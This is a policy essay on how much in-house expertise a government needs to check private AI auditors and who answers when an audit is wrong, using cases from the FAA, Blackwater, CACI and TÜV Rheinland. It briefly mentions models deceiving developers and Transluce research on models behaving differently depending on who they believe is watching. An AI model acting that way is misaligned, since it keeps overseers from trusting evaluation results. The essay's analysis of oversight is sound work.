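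The inspector general's February 2021 report was more restrained. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in the process led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. The report also found that Boeing's unit wasn't independent enough and that the FAA had not yet focused its supervision on the greatest risks.

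A shortage of staff explains only part of this. Some FAA employees knew that Boeing had made the software more powerful, but the colleagues who needed to know didn't find out. When specialists objected to other Boeing designs, their managers could overrule them. An AI agency could hire 300 testers and still fail the same way if the people who read a model's logs never spoke to the people who approve the audit.

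### The door plug and the powers the FAA took back

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in the United States for 20 months. By its own count, it spent about 60,000 hours reviewing the changes to the aircraft, or roughly 30 years for one person. In 2019 it also stopped letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificate that each new 737 MAX needs before delivery, in addition to the FAA's approval of the overall design. The FAA withdrew the same power for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the members of units like Boeing's, and to check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features.

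On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that the panel's four bolts were missing. Boeing factory workers had opened the panel for a repair without recording that they had done so, and nobody had put the bolts back. The board mainly blamed Boeing's training, guidance and supervision of factory workers, but also faulted the Federal Aviation Administration's inspections and enforcement.

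By then the FAA had been issuing the certificates for new 737 MAXs itself for more than four years, but its final check did not catch the missing bolts because an inspector can't see behind the cabin wall of a finished aircraft. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told Congress in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off and had focused too much on auditing paperwork. The FAA put more inspectors in the factories and limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month.

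In September 2025 the FAA began to give Boeing back some of its power to issue certificates. Boeing and the FAA would issue them in alternate weeks, which the FAA said would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production. In October the FAA raised the production limit to 42 planes a month.

Alternating is a sensible way to delegate, because the public inspectors keep practising the work and can compare their results with the company's. An AI agency could similarly test one model in three itself and leave the rest to private evaluators.

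### The case for delegated certification

US aviation authorities have relied on private examiners since the 1920s, and flying became much safer over the following decades. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a US passenger flight killed more than one person, excluding small commuter aircraft. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that the FAA should keep delegating. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told senators that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

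This record shows that flying can be very safe under extensive delegation, but not that delegation made it safer, because engines, pilot training and the sharing of safety data improved over the same period. The FAA had also certified aircraft for decades before it delegated so much of the work, and crashes are public and leave wreckage to examine. An agency that delegates AI testing may lack both that experience and such visible evidence of failure, since its evaluators' worst mistakes can stay hidden.

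### The Coast Guard's Deepwater programme

Deepwater was a US Coast Guard programme to replace or modernise its ships, aircraft and communications. The Coast Guard lacked the staff to manage such a large project, so in 2002 it hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to manage it. The contractors designed the overall fleet, chose many of the suppliers and led the teams that settled technical questions. They also certified that some of their own work met the requirements.

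One of the first projects was to lengthen old patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet. Coast Guard and Navy engineers doubted the strength of the longer hulls, but they had little authority over the design. The contractors converted eight of a planned 49 boats before cracks and buckling appeared. In November 2006 the Coast Guard took all eight out of service, having spent nearly $100 million on them. The estimated cost of the whole programme had risen from $17 billion to $24 billion, though much of the increase came from new security duties after the September 2001 attacks.

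In April 2007 Admiral Thad Allen, the head of the Coast Guard, said that the service had "relied too much on contractors to do the work of government". The Coast Guard took over management of the programme and gave its own engineers more authority over designs. Congress later restricted its use of contractors as overall managers. But the Coast Guard was slow to rebuild its expertise. Years later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, was still reporting shortages of procurement staff.

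Allen also gave a larger role to the American Bureau of Shipping, an independent organisation that checks whether ships meet engineering standards. The Coast Guard could use these private checks more safely once its own engineers had the authority to act on the results.

### Government AI testing in the United States and Britain

The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI (Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), was first called the AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The think tank IFP puts CAISSI's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million.

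The number of people who work there is harder to find. In May 2026 the technology news site The Next Web reported "fewer than 200 staff". Split among 200 people, $10 million is $50,000 each, which wouldn't cover a specialist's salary, let alone computing. The real number is probably far lower, unless other agencies pay many of the staff.

The centre has also had trouble keeping leaders. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, gave up valuable shares and moved across the country to run it in April, but the White House removed him after four days. His successor resigned within months. ABC News reported in November that the head of the centre's parent institute was also serving as the centre's acting director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a reported plan to transfer three more senior officials. These departures could do more damage than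 a small budget, because a new director can't quickly replace what experienced testers know.

Britain's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, strategy and operations teams. The one-eighth comparison puts its budget at about $80 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million in October. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracting skilled people despite paying less than private companies.

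With its own experts, the British government also has advisers who don't depend on an AI company for fees. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that the institute briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the growing risks from AI, and that he asked it to publish the letter. He also offered its evaluations to AI companies and its expertise to other countries.

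#### Testing agreements without legal powers

OpenAI and Anthropic have let the US centre test their models before and after release since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, by which time the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. Meta, which later signed the Accord, was not among the five. The companies often submit versions with the safeguards removed so testers can see what the underlying model can do.

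The companies can withdraw from these agreements at any time. The centre can't demand a model, compel a company to disclose information or stop a release. The British institute can't compel companies to share their models either, and it depends mostly on companies based in another country.

That dependence caused trouble in September 2026, when, according to a Politico report cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute's staff still had the skills to test the models, but they couldn't do so until the institute regained access 17 days later. A government that wants to check private auditors therefore needs a legal right of access as well as its own experts.

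Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill in June to establish the US centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many technical experts it could hire.

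### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the intelligence agencies a larger role in AI testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) required officials to create, within 60 days, a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

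Developers can ask whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order states that nothing in this voluntary arrangement authorises a compulsory licence.

Companies may still feel obliged to take part. Tillipman (2026) points out in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the leading developers sell to the federal government or want to. An agency could favour bidders whose models have gone through the process, and later make it a requirement. Tillipman expects agencies to rely on this central assessment because they generally lack the expertise or equipment to test an advanced model's cyber abilities themselves.

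Tillipman argues that the order gave the main decision to the wrong part of government. The Commerce Department's centre had the testing experience and the agreements with companies, but the order only requires officials to consult its parent institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre as only peripherally involved in other important decisions by the administration, such as imposing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delaying, then approving, OpenAI's GPT 5.6.

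Choosing the NSA makes sense because it knows a great deal about computer attacks and has access to intelligence that the Commerce Department's centre may not see. The federal government could therefore do more about cyber risks than the centre's small budget suggests. But the classified process covers only cyber abilities, so it won't provide the government with staff who can tell whether a model is deceiving its developers or could help someone grow a virus. Splitting the work between agencies could also keep knowledge from the officials who need it, as happened at the FAA.

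### Tests that need classified knowledge

Some tests require information that most private evaluators can't lawfully see. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, because US law classifies information about their design from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has no connection to the government. An evaluator without a clearance therefore can't hold the official information needed to judge a model's answer about how to build a warhead. For this reason, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads. The agency tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks and in 2025 helped develop a filter for detecting dangerous conversations.

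Contractors can do secret work. Private employees can hold security clearances, and outside organisations run the US nuclear weapons laboratories under contract. But competition is weak when few people have both the clearance and the skills, and people without clearance can't check the work. The agency needs its own cleared employees who can recognise a poor test, because nobody else is likely to point one out.

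### How many people would be enough

Stein and colleagues based their estimate of hundreds of public staff for a large jurisdiction on other industries. For each industry, they counted the people who work on auditing at US public bodies, then adjusted the number to fit an American AI industry worth $25 billion.

| Industry | Public auditing staff | Adjusted to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
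| Aircraft certification | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues call these rough first estimates and accept that the size of an industry may not determine how many audits it needs. The AI industry has grown far beyond $25 billion since 2024, and rescaling the estimates to its current size would produce implausibly large agencies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit corporation that inspects auditors, had several hundred employees, so the figure for company accounts can't include it.

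Counting tests gives a separate check on the estimate. Suppose six companies each release two major models a year, and each model needs tests for three critical risks, which makes 36 tests. If each test takes 10 to 100 people one month, in line with the estimates that Stein and colleagues gathered, the total is 360 to 3,600 person-months, or 30 to 300 full-time staff. If the agency repeated only one test in five and private evaluators did the rest, it would need about 6 to 60 people. Neither range includes managers, lawyers or the people who would write standards or inspect auditors.

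A government that delegates most of its testing can manage with a much smaller team, but that team needs a wide range of skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). A public team that only checks auditors probably doesn't need to match every role, but it needs someone in each important field who can question a specialist's report. Two people in each field would be safer, in case one resigns.

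Public oversight also needs money for equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged US centre with its own high-security computing. The centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Even the lowest running cost is more than six times what Congress provided for 2026.

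### Secret tests and public trust

Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that, about a week after the June order, administration officials told the Commerce Department's centre to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. In August, Axios reported that the White House would not publish the new testing framework either.

Writing for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that secret government testing defeats its own purpose. People want a government evaluation so that someone other than the company checks its safety claims. If the government hides the criteria, the results and even the names of the companies involved, the public has to take the word of the White House and the companies. Results might then look like political favours or punishments. Londoño accepts that officials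 should withhold details that would help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

Londoño is right about the criteria but goes too far in suggesting that a secretive framework is worse than none, because a secret test can still find a flaw that the company then fixes before release. Secrecy does more harm over time, because outside researchers can't point out that the government's tests have become too easy and legislators can't tell whether its testers are competent. The agency could then lose its expertise without anyone outside noticing.

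Tillipman reasonably proposes publishing a common method, keeping the test questions secret, and putting classified threats in a restricted annex. The government could also publish how many evaluations it completed, how many people worked on them, and how often it disagreed with a private auditor, none of which would help an attacker.

### Signs that capacity has fallen too far

The most useful warning sign is that the agency can't repeat an auditor's test. Officials can check this by choosing two tasks from a recent audit report and having their own staff run them in the time they would have for a real decision. If the agency lacks the people, the computing power or the right to use the model, it has to take the auditor's result on trust.

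*AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (MLex, 2026) reports the British institute's finding that tests run with less computing power can underestimate what a model can do. An agency with little money should therefore repeat a few of the auditor's tasks with the full computing budget, rather than all of them with a fraction of it. Its staff should also be able to explain why a result differs from the auditor's, which may happen even with equal computing power. Krywko, for example, reports research by Transluce in which models changed their behaviour slightly depending on who they believed was talking to them.

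Another sign is that the agency has never sent a report back. Auditors make mistakes, so an agency that accepts every report probably isn't reading them closely. It's also a bad sign if the contractor drafts the requirements for its own next contract because nobody else can. A further sign is that officials learn from a final report, or from the news, that a company substantially changed a model after testing began. The FAA's certification engineers were in a similar position with MCAS.

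An agency that shows none of these signs might still be unable to spot a subtle error. It can test its reviewers by asking a second evaluator to write a report with a serious flaw, such as a test that stopped after one attempt when the model would have succeeded on the tenth. The agency would mix this report in with genuine ones without telling the reviewers which is flawed. If they approve it, the agency should not delegate more work until it has hired or trained people who would have caught the flaw.

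## Settling who answers when an audit is wrong

Even an agency with excellent reviewers will sometimes accept a wrong audit. Suppose a private evaluator reports that a model can't break into hospital networks, the agency agrees, and two months later criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. Patients die because ambulances have to take them farther away. Their families will want to know who made the mistake and who will compensate them.

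If federal employees had run the test, the families could request the records, and members of Congress could question the head of the agency. Many such rules apply only to public bodies and their staff, so hiring a private auditor can remove several of them at once. The table summarizes the US position.

| Kind of accountability | Federal employees run the test | The agency hires an auditor | The AI company hires an auditor |
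|---|---|---|---|
| Public records | The Freedom of Information Act covers the test records, with exceptions for secrets | The Act usually covers only what the agency has obtained | The Act doesn't cover what the company and auditor keep |
| Constitutional duties | Apply in full | Apply only if courts treat the auditor as acting for the state | Rarely apply |
| Ethics rules | Criminal law bars employees from matters in which they have a financial interest | Mostly contract terms | Contract terms and professional codes |
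| Political responsibility | The agency's head answers for the test | The agency's head answers for choosing and supervising the auditor | No official answers for the audit |
| Lawsuits by victims | Possible against the government, but not over policy choices | Possible against the auditor, unless it did what the government lawfully directed | Possible against the auditor, if it owed the victims a duty of care |

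Access to records is the easiest of these to lose. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), critics of a federally funded diabetes study asked for the raw data, which private researchers held. The Supreme Court ruled that the data weren't agency records, because the agency had paid for the study but never obtained the data. An agency overseeing AI can avoid this by requiring its auditor to hand over the test logs, and it can also write ethics rules into the contract. But the families usually can't enforce that contract themselves, and an agency that approved a bad audit may be reluctant to.

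### The Nisour Square shootings

Military contracting is the hardest test of accountability for private firms because the harm is severe and victims have tried almost every legal route.

On 16 September 2007, guards from Blackwater, a security company that protected American diplomats for the State Department, opened fire in Nisour Square, a busy traffic circle in Baghdad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Blackwater Employee RE-Sentenced for Fatal 2007 Shooting at Nisur Square* (2019) reports 14 deaths, all unarmed civilians. The Congressional Research Service's *Private Security Contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan* gives an earlier count of 17.

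It was unclear whose law applied to contractors in Iraq. They were then immune from Iraqi legal proceedings. It was also doubtful that American courts-martial could try them, because the Supreme Court had ruled decades earlier that the military couldn't constitutionally try civilians who accompanied it abroad. Most US criminal statutes don't apply overseas. Congress had partly closed this gap in 2000 with a law covering civilians who worked for the Defense Department or its contractors. In 2004, after the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, it extended the law to other agencies' contractors, but only "to the extent" that their employment related to supporting the Defense Department's mission.

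Blackwater's guards argued that protecting diplomats didn't count as supporting the military's mission. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Nicholas Slatten* (2017), almost ten years after the shootings. It reasoned that the diplomats were helping to rebuild Iraq, which was part of the military's mission by then, and that the guards had freed soldiers for other work.

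The prosecution nearly collapsed for a different reason. A judge dismissed the case in 2009 because some of the prosecutors' evidence relied on statements that the State Department had required the guards to give straight after the shootings. The appeals court revived the case in 2011, and in 2014 a jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of first-degree murder and three other guards of manslaughter. In its 2017 decision, the court ordered a new trial for Slatten and new sentences for the others, whose terms fell in 2019 from just over 30 years each to between about 12½ and 15 years. A jury convicted Slatten again, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Blackwater Employee Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Murder in 2007 Shooting* reports that he received life without parole.

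On 22 December 2020, President Trump gave all four men full and unconditional pardons. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Presidential Pardons*, a notice to the victims, explains that nobody can appeal a pardon.

### The Abu Ghraib lawsuit against CACI

CACI, a Virginia company, supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib, the Iraqi prison where Americans tortured detainees in 2003 and 2004. In a lawsuit that began in 2008, three former detainees argued that the interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" detainees for questioning. They didn't claim that CACI's interrogators had abused them directly, according to Fortune (2024). CACI says people have wrongly linked it to the military police's actions.

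The jury in the first trial, in April 2024, couldn't agree on a verdict. In November a second jury awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, $42 million in all. An appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026.

Three months later, in *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, the Supreme Court held that courts may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute for modern violations of international norms. The detainees had sued under that 1789 law. On 28 August the appeals court reversed itself and ordered their case dismissed, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) explains. The court rejected the detainees' argument that CACI's conduct corresponded to piracy, which the statute still covers.

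The detainees asked the Supreme Court on 30 November to restore the verdict. The case has involved more than 25 motions to dismiss and seven appeals, according to their lawyers' announcement, the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026). After 18 years, the detainees have won a jury verdict but have no judgment they can collect. The appeals court ruled that they no longer had a right to sue under that statute, but it did not find that CACI had behaved lawfully.

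### The defences that contractors claim

Contractors sued over government work usually argue that the government's legal protection should extend to them. The Supreme Court narrowed those arguments twice in 2026.

The oldest comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A contractor built dikes on the Missouri River for the federal government, and the diverted water washed away almost 100 acres of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that the contractor wasn't liable, because the government had lawfully authorised the work and the contractor had done it as instructed.

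Detainees sued GEO Group, which runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado, over rules that made them clean common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours of solitary confinement, and over a programme that paid $1 a day for other work. GEO claimed that *Yearsley* gave it immunity from the lawsuit itself, so it could appeal before any trial. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided in February 2026 and reproduced by FindLaw, all nine Supreme Court justices rejected that claim. *Yearsley* provides a defence to liability, which a contractor loses if it exceeded its instructions or if the instructions were unlawful. A contractor that fails to persuade the trial judge must therefore go through the trial before it can appeal.

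*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer has a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government about the dangers it knew of.

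Military contractors have also relied on the combatant-activities exception, which keeps the government immune from claims arising from wartime combat. Some appeals courts had extended this protection to contractors under military command, even those accused of disobeying the military's instructions.

In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* that a wounded soldier could sue a military contractor, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the contractor's lax supervision of a worker. In 2016 the worker, who was employed by one of Fluor's subcontractors and secretly working for the Taliban, blew himself up at an American air base in Afghanistan. He killed five people and wounded 17, including the soldier, Winston Hencely, who had confronted him. The army had approved the man despite knowing about his past links to the Taliban,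 but its investigators mainly blamed Fluor, which was supposed to keep him in constant view outside his workplace and had let him borrow tools that he used to build the bomb. The case has gone back to the lower courts, which have not yet decided whether Fluor was negligent.

### What carries over to auditors

Auditors don't shoot or interrogate anyone, so the combatant-activities exception is mostly irrelevant to them. Their mistakes also lead to harm less directly, because an AI company has to release the model, and usually somebody else has to misuse it, before a bad audit hurts anyone.

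The question of who gave the instructions does carry over to auditors, at least those that a federal agency hires. Suppose the agency's contract requires 20 attempts on each practice network, and the model would have succeeded on the fiftieth. The auditor has a good defence under *Yearsley* if it made all 20 attempts, and none if it made only five. If the contract didn't specify a number and the auditor chose five, the defence probably also fails, because the agency didn't direct that choice.

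This gives a precise written standard a drawback, because the more exactly officials specify a test, the more an auditor can blame the specification. The families might then have no claim against the auditor, which did as it was told, or against the government, because federal law probably protects the choice of a pass mark from lawsuits as a policy decision. A precise standard is still worth having, but officials should publish it under their own names so that voters and legislators know whom to blame. An agency could also adopt *Boyle*'s last condition and deny the defence to an auditor that knew 20 attempts were too few and didn't warn anyone.

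The Nisour Square case also shows why separate teams should handle a safety inquiry and any related criminal case. If an agency forces an auditor's employees to explain a failed test, it may later be unable to prosecute any who lied in the original report.

Auditors hired by AI companies can't normally use these defences, because they aren't carrying out the government's instructions. The better precedent for them is the case of a European certifier that overlooked a fraud.

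### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

PIP, a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants, needed approval from a notified body to sell them in the EU. Notified bodies are organisations, usually private, that member states designate to check products. PIP appointed and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company.

From October 2002, the French company PIP filled many of its breast implants with an unapproved silicone gel. Its auditor, TÜV, kept renewing PIP's approval. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. Health authorities in several countries advised women to have the implants removed, because they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. A court later convicted PIP's managers of fraud, but PIP was insolvent, so many of the women sued TÜV.

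TÜV had examined PIP's quality system and the design file for the implants. Its auditors also visited regularly and looked at the purchasing department. They announced their visits, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the unapproved gel. They didn't take implants from the production line for analysis or compare the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it made.

That comparison would have exposed the fraud. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, describes how PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its purchasing database but left the figures for approved gel unchanged. In 2004 it bought no approved gel but made about 20,000 implants.

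#### The EU ruling and the German cases

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000, and the German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret the medical-device rules. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine products or read a manufacturer's business records. If it had evidence that a product might break the rules, however, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the products, but it left each country's law to decide when those people could claim compensation.

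Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim four months later, as DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017) reports. The German courts had seen no warning signs that should have made TÜV look further. In *VII ZR 151/18* (2020), the same court ruled that patients couldn't rely on TÜV's contract with PIP. That ruling doesn't rule out another kind of claim under German law, that TÜV had broken a statute meant to protect patients.

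#### The French judgments

A French appeals court in Aix-en-Provence applied the same EU ruling and reached the opposite result in February 2021, holding TÜV and its French subsidiary liable. The court's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that the judges accepted claims from 13,456 women and upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each for anxiety, pending medical assessments. They rejected claims from another 6,205 women whose documents didn't establish that they had the certified model.

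TÜV argued that matching gel purchases to implants was complicated because PIP bought many materials for many products. It also argued that professional standards called only for periodic audits and sampling unless something looked wrong. The Cour de cassation rejected these arguments. TÜV's auditors had themselves checked the purchasing department, where the missing gel was an obvious anomaly. Asking the only approved supplier would have confirmed it, and a surprise visit would have uncovered the rest of the fraud.

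The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in 2023 but sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon. The Aix judges had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and they thought auditors should have noticed it in November 2004.

The French approach suits AI auditing better. If only the warning signs an auditor noticed count against it, the auditor is safer if it reads carelessly. For example, an AI company might tell its auditor that it ran the full set of safety tests on all 12 versions of a model, while its computing records show enough time for only five. An auditor that has those records should have to check the claim against them, even if no professional standard mentions computing records.

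#### Tighter rules for notified bodies

The EU also changed the rules so that certifiers couldn't rely on announced visits. Under the Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, notified bodies must make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples of its products. For the riskiest devices, which include breast implants, they must where appropriate check that the quantity of materials matches the quantity of finished products. Notified bodies must also carry liability insurance, unless the state covers them. The regulation still leaves patients' claims against them to national law, so patients with claims like Schmitt's could again win in one country and lose in another.

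### Notified bodies in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies for some of the systems it classifies as high-risk, but it lets companies assess most of them themselves:

- For software used in hiring, exam grading, credit scoring and most other listed uses, the company does its own assessment.
- For biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, the company can assess itself if it has fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body. If the user is a police or immigration authority, a public authority takes the notified body's place.
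- For AI inside a product such as a medical device, the company follows the rules for that product, which often require a notified body.

General-purpose models, including frontier models, don't go through notified bodies, and the outside evaluators in the code of practice have no comparable legal status. The Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance, but that requirement doesn't apply to organizations like METR or Apollo Research when they test a frontier model.

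### Should auditors owe a duty to victims?

An auditor's contract can limit its liability to its client, often to the size of the fee. The contract usually can't take away the rights of people who didn't sign it, but they first have to persuade a court that the auditor owed them a duty of care, and courts have disagreed for a century about when auditors do.

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue accountants for carelessly certifying a borrower's false accounts, because anyone who read the accounts might then sue for any amount. It did allow a claim for fraud. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in a pair of shoes sue the magazine that had given them its seal of approval. In *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), Britain's House of Lords wouldn't let cargo owners sue a ship-inspection society after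 its surveyor allowed a damaged ship to sail and the ship sank. The judges feared that such claims would upset how shipowners and cargo owners already shared and insured their losses.

The families of the hospital patients have a stronger claim than a lender, because the patients suffered physical harm. They would still have to prove that a competent audit would have prevented that harm. In the PIP case that was fairly easy, since TÜV could have withdrawn its approval and PIP couldn't have sold the implants without it. An AI company under the White House Accord can release a model whatever its auditor finds, so the auditor's lawyers would argue that an honest report might not have prevented the harm.

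A legislature that wants victims to have a remedy should therefore create it explicitly. CACI's opponents relied for 18 years on a right that judges had inferred from a 1789 statute and that courts later eliminated.

#### The risk of driving auditors out

Auditors have a reasonable objection to unlimited liability. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million for an audit and thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a successful $2 billion claim. The expected cost is $2 million, the whole fee. The evaluator might decline the work, charge much more or qualify its report so heavily that nobody could rely on it. Frontier AI has few qualified auditors, so losing two or three could leave nobody to test for some risks. The medical-device market offers some support for this concern. After the EU tightened its rules, the number of notified bodies fell and manufacturers complained of long waits, although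 stricter approval was a bigger cause than lawsuits.

On the other hand, liability doesn't deter an auditor with nothing to lose from passing a system that should fail. The Aix court approved provisional payments of about €40 million, which a large inspection company can probably survive. An evaluator with 30 employees would go bankrupt before paying that much. As with penalties for a false pass, raising the judgment beyond what it could pay wouldn't deter it any further.

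These arguments are more compatible than they seem. Unlimited liability deters the auditors with the most to lose, such as large accounting firms, but hardly affects a small company with almost no assets. It could therefore shrink the market and leave it with worse auditors.

#### Insurance and caps

Compulsory insurance would partly solve this, because victims would have someone to collect from and an insurer would want to see how the auditor works before covering it. But an insured auditor no longer pays for its own mistakes, so auditors should have to pay part of each claim. Policies also often exclude deliberate wrongdoing, which would leave the victims of the most dishonest audits unpaid. A statute could require the insurer to pay these victims first and let it recover the money from the auditor.

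Insurers will probably refuse unlimited cover for catastrophic AI risks, so compulsory insurance needs a cap. Under the US SAFETY Act of 2002, which Congress passed to encourage the development of anti-terrorism technology, the government decides how much insurance a seller needs, and the seller's liability after a terrorist attack cannot exceed that amount.

If a liability cap is meant to encourage careful work, it should be high enough to make another month of testing worth the auditor's money. Suppose that month costs $1 million and reduces the chance of missing a disaster by two percentage points. The extra testing saves the auditor money only if it would owe more than $50 million for a missed disaster. If victims would win only half of their cases, the threshold rises to $100 million. Both amounts are far more than a small evaluator could pay from its own funds, which is another reason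 to rely mainly on back-checks.

Even $100 million may be much too little to compensate the victims of a disaster. The AI company should therefore remain the main defendant. It built the model, decided to release it and earned far more from it than the auditor did. The EU's revised product-liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let injured people claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The rules don't cover independent certifiers.

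A sensible arrangement would cap an auditor's liability for ordinary carelessness, require insurance up to the cap, and remove the cap for an auditor that knew its report was false or didn't care whether it was true. Germany has a similar arrangement for auditors of listed companies, and it removed their cap for gross negligence after Wirecard collapsed. AI companies also shouldn't be allowed to promise to reimburse their auditors' losses. US securities regulators have long treated such promises as a threat to an accountant's independence.

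#### Protection for honest testing

Auditors can also face lawsuits for doing their job properly. Anti-hacking laws may cover a tester who gets around a model's safeguards without permission, and many companies' terms of use forbid the attempt. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't prevent companies from suing, and a later administration can change it. An auditor with a contract has permission to test, but the company could still sue it for defamation or breach of confidence over a damaging report.

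If an AI company can sue an auditor for wrongly failing it, but the public can't sue when an auditor wrongly passes a company, the law encourages auditors to be lenient. A statute should protect testers who stay within an agreed scope, report what they find to the company or a public agency, and avoid harming users. This protection should cover honest adverse findings that turn out to be mistaken. A 1995 law already protects accountants from private lawsuits over the contents of their reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

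This protection shouldn't cover anyone who carelessly declares a model safe. Reporting a possible danger usually causes, at worst, a delay and some lost sales, while a wrong assurance of safety may encourage thousands of people to rely on the model.

### Should a clean audit protect the AI company in court?

AI companies would be more willing to accept strict audits if a good result helped them in later lawsuits. One version of a California proposal for licensed private verifiers offered this kind of protection. This protection could also help courts, since a jury may find it easier to decide whether a company met a published standard than whether it took "reasonable care" with a technology that few jurors understand.

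But the defence also gives companies more reason to look for a lenient auditor. If a company expects to pay $400 million in claims over a model and a clean audit would halve that, the audit is worth $200 million to it. If the audit was wrong, the victims bear the loss. With the auditor's liability capped and the company protected, the families in the hospital case could be left with almost nothing.

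The US Supreme Court has considered whether a regulator's review of a medical device protects the manufacturer from lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it let a patient sue over a pacemaker that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared through a type of quick review that averaged about 20 hours. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked most state-law claims over a heart catheter that had gone through the agency's full approval process, which averaged about 1,200 hours. In the full process, the agency examined whether the device was safe, while in the quick one it mainly checked whether the device resembled one already on the market. Both reviews were done by a public agency. There is a much weaker case for letting an audit displace a jury's judgement when the company chose the auditor, set the standard and controlled the auditor's access.

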